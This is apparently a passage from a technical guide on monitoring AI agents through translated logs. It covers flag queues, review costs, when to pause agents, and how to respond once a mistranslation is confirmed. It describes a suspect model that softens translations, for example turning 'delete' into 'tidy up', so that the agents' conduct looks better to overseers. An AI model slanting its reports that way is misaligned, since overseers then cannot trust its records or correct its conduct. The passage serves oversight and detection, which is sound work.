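If any of three independent checkers can raise a flag, the example produces 1,510 flags, 98 of which mark misrenderings. Reviewing them costs $7,550, compared with $2,835 with one checker. At the usual sensitivity of 80%, reviewers would find 78 of the misrenderings. But if the longer queue tired them and their sensitivity fell below 59%, they would find fewer than with one checker. The overseer could tell whether this was happening by seeding the queue with known errors.

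Grouping flags that involve the same disputed term saves time without hiding anything. A specialist can decide once what *Protokoll* means on a given server, and a reviewer can then go through the related passages quickly. Limiting the number of passages each person reads in a day should also help.

Delay grows faster than the number of flags. A reviewer who takes five minutes per passage can handle 12 an hour. If flags arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives

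average time from flag to verdict = 1 / (passages reviewed per hour − flags arriving per hour).

The average is 20 minutes at nine flags an hour and 60 minutes at 11. At 12 or more, the backlog keeps growing. A small change to the flagging threshold can therefore delay reviews until after the damage is done. Even with no new flags, one reviewer would need 72 hours, or nine full working days, to check the 867 passages in the example.

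The overseer should order the queue by expected loss per minute of review rather than by arrival time, and put passages first if the harm would grow while they wait.

For the most serious flags, the overseer may need to pause the agents before anyone has read the passage. Let *q* be the chance that the flag is a real misrendering that hides something harmful, *h* the damage per hour if so, and *b* the cost per hour of a pause. Pausing makes sense when

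*q* × *h* > *b*.

If every real misrendering hid something harmful, a fresh flag would have a *q* of 12.7%, and the hourly damage would have to be about eight times the cost of a pause for pausing to be worthwhile. Once one reviewer has reported a misrendering, *q* rises to about 92%, assuming that reviewers wrongly report 1% of sound passages. Pausing is then worthwhile even if the damage is only slightly greater than the cost of the pause. For most flags, it makes sense to get a quick first reading before pausing. The second reviewer can work during the pause, and having one check every report in the example would add only about $330.

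### After a confirmed misrendering

Nobody seems to have tested what an overseer should do once reviewers confirm a mistranslation. Correcting the sentence is not enough, because the same fault may affect other passages and people may already have acted on the wrong version.

The overseer should first save the source text, every rendering and the reviewers' notes where the suspect model can't reach them. Someone should also list the decisions that relied on the false rendering. If an engineer closed an incident because they read that the log had only been "tidied up", the incident needs reopening, whatever caused the error.

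The next step is to review earlier renderings with the same feature. The search has to cover the source text, because the misrendering may have removed the relevant word from the English. For example, a search for "delete" would miss passages where *löschen* became "tidy up". If *löschen* and its close relatives occur in 240 earlier passages, reading them all costs $1,200. If 5% of them are misrendered, the break-even loss for that group is $125, far below the $2,106 for unflagged passages in general.

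A misrendering found in the random sample deserves a wider response than one the software flagged, because the automatic check missed it. With 300 of the 9,433 unflagged passages sampled and a sensitivity of 0.8, one find represents an estimated 39 misrenderings, with a very wide margin of error. If the checking translator repeated the error, the overseer needs a different translator or more human review. If the two versions differed and the comparer missed it, the overseer can improve the comparer and rerun it on all the stored pairs. Rerunning it with GPT-5.6 Terra would cost about $180 at the prices above.

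The overseer should then draw a new random sample from the affected category, such as messages about logs or everything in one language. If reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.8 read 150 passages and find no misrenderings, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the misrendering rate in that category. If they find several, they should read the whole category.

Confirmed translation errors can also reveal a slant. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote which version can mark whether each error makes the agents look better, worse or neither. If 20 errors affect how the agents look, and each is equally likely to help or hurt them, 16 or more would be favourable by chance only 0.6% of the time. Finding 16 would therefore be good evidence of slant, though not of intent. The comparer may catch some kinds of error more often than others, so errors from the random sample are better evidence,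 if there are enough of them.

A strong lean in the suspect model's translations is a good reason to stop using it for any record that reflects on its own conduct or that of related agents. It could still translate routine manuals, where it has less incentive to soften a sentence and the overseer can tolerate a few ordinary mistakes.
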